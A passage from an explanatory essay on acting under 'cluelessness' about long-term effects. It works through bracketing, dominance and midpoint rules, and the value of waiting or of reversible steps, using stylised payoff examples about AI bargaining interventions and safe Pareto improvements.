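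The argument depends on how wide the range of reasonable probabilities is. If *p* were between 0.6 and 0.7, the intervention would gain 1.2 to 3.4 units and there would be no dilemma. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any plausible imprecision undermines the case for focusing on the far future. For example, they don't think a reasonable set of beliefs would include the belief that efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, since many unknown causal pathways connect today's actions to the far future. Bargaining experiments can narrow the range for an intervention's immediate effects, but they provide very little evidence about these longer pathways.

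### Setting aside what nobody can estimate

Kollin and colleagues propose that people base decisions on the effects they aren't clueless about, and "bracket" the rest. They illustrate this with a choice between donating to a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children and one that provides malaria nets. In their stylised version, the wish is worth 1 unit to one child and the net 10 to another.

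Saving lives may also affect population growth and natural resources. Future generations get −100 units if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor funds the nets. The wish is then worth 6 units in total, while the nets are worth between −60 and +15, so neither is better overall. Bracketing sets aside the effect on future generations, which leaves the nets worth 10 units and the wish worth 1, so the nets are better.

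The same reasoning could justify the invented intervention. Suppose 22*p* − 12 covers only its effects on the distant future, and it also saves companies A and B 2 units now. The total lies between −1.2 and +5.4, so it could be negative or positive, but the 2 units alone are a reason to go ahead. A reviewer who accepted bracketing could therefore judge interventions mainly by their near-term effects on identifiable parties.

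It matters how the reviewer decides what to set aside. In the next table, also from Kollin and colleagues, each cell lists the payoffs to three people, and nobody has any idea how likely the event is.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| **Option 2** | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

"Bottom-up" bracketing ignores each person for whom the comparison is unclear. That leaves only the first person, who does better under option 1. Yet option 2 produces 20 units in total whatever happens, and option 1 produces only 11. "Top-down" bracketing uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, so this version favors option 2, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it. Similarly, a reviewer may not know whether A or B will gain from an intervention but still know that their combined gain will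 be positive.

### The main objection to bracketing

Both versions can rank options in a circle. Here the payoffs are to two people, and the event's probability is again completely unknown.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| **Y** | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| **Z** | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Only the first person's comparison of X and Y is clear, and it favours X, so X beats Y. Y beats Z for the same reason. Both people's comparisons of X and Z are clear, and the second person gains more from Z than the first loses, so Z beats X. Critics object that someone who chose this way could lose value through a series of trades and get nothing in return. For example, a funder who ranked three projects this way might pay to switch between them and end up back at the first.

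Kollin and colleagues reply that people should first rule out any plan that requires a step clearly worse in total than another workable plan, and use bracketing only to choose among the plans that remain. In the standard example of a harmful series of trades, this leaves plans that end with Y or Z, and bracketing picks Y, so nobody gives up value for nothing. This solution sometimes requires a choice that bracketing would reject in a direct comparison of two options. They also suspect it may fail to recommend gathering information when it should, which would be a serious gap for a programme like strategic readiness that depends on learning when to act.

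A more practical doubt is whether bracketing gives any advice in real cases. DiGiovanni, who helped develop bracketing, was a judge in an essay competition on cluelessness, where one winning essay defended the bottom-up version (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). He praised the essay but was pessimistic that the best-justified versions of bracketing would guide action. Malaria nets, for example, seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how these effects balance. A donor can easily bracket "future generations" as a single group, but considering each person separately may bring back the original problem.

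### Comparing versions of an intervention

A reviewer can often tell which version of an intervention is better without knowing whether either is better than nothing. Suppose a safeguard, such as a delay before commitments become binding, adds 1 unit to the value of the invented intervention without affecting *p*. The ranges with and without the safeguard overlap heavily, and both include zero. But the version with the safeguard is 1 unit better at every value of *p*, so the reviewer can confidently reject the version without it. This works only if the safeguard doesn't change the long-term effects.

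Elliott Thornley's essay extends this idea to options that are less alike. Suppose a compromise version of the intervention is worth 10*p* − 6, which ranges from −2 to +1. Tossing a coin to choose between the original intervention and doing nothing is worth 11*p* − 6 on average, which is higher at every possible *p*. So the compromise is a poor choice, even though nobody knows whether the original intervention is better than doing nothing. Aldred and Tremlett quote Clifton's doubts about whether people can identify such options in practice and whether they must prefer to randomise.

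Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, suggested grading options instead, for example by comparing the midpoints of their ranges. The invented intervention's midpoint is +0.1, which slightly favours acting. But if the lowest reasonable value of *p* is 0.38 instead of 0.4, the midpoint falls to −0.12. Clifton objected that the boundaries of people's beliefs are too vague for this kind of calculation. The judges reported that the winning essays hadn't significantly changed their minds about cluelessness.

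### Acting without a reliable verdict

Being unable to estimate a project's long-term effects is not a reason for funders to reject it, because nobody can estimate the long-term effects of inaction either. If conflict researchers do nothing, companies will still train agents to negotiate, and early AIs may still commit to incompatible demands.

It can make sense to wait for better evidence before deciding whether to intervene. Suppose next year's evidence will show whether *p* is 0.4 or 0.7. Intervening now leads to an expected loss of 3.2 units or an expected gain of 3.4. Waiting, and then intervening only if the evidence is favourable, leads to an expected gain of either zero or 3.4, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is attractive if the delay does little harm and the evidence will actually arrive. For effects a century from now, another year of experiments won't provide that evidence.

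DiGiovanni's efforts to preserve the option of using SPIs follow similar reasoning. He hopes to produce a checklist of simple mistakes that would rule SPIs out, and doesn't plan to press for expensive or far-reaching changes to training. He would reconsider if most of the danger turned out to come from something a checklist can't address, such as a general race to make commitments.

Narrow interventions are safer because they have fewer side effects, and reversible ones are safer because someone can limit the damage. If a developer could notice the invented intervention failing and stop it after a quarter of the harm had occurred, the possible loss would fall from 12 units to 3. The expected value would become 13*p* − 3, which ranges from 2.2 to 6.1 over the reasonable values of *p*, so the intervention would be worth trying even if no one learned more about *p*.

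How well an intervention's effects must be predicted depends on whether harm would appear early and whether the developer could stop it. A company can remove a bargaining instruction from its agents within days if they begin to demand too much, but it can't withdraw a published method for making threats credible or release an AI from a binding commitment. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before someone publishes a new commitment device than before a company tries one in a closed test.
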